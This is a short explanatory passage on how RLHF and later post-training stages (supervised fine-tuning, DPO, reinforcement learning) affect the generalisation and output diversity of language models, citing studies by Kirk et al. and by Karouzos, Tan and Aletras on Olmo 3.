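Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF generalized better than supervised fine-tuning to data unlike the training data, and that its outputs were less varied. This is evidence that preference training can help outside its training distribution, but the study compared training methods, so it doesn't show that wider margins caused either change or that the model had to lose variety to generalize.

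Later work suggests that the loss of variety depends heavily on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same three stages with different data. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

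| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained on reasoning traces) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (trained on broader data) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which already had little before DPO. On a few math and coding tasks, DPO increased diversity slightly. As with confident errors, supervised fine-tuning accounts for a large part of the change, so comparing a base model with a finished one would overstate the effect of preference training.

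Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following formatting instructions, and 38% remained on short programming problems. In creative writing, both finished versions lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.
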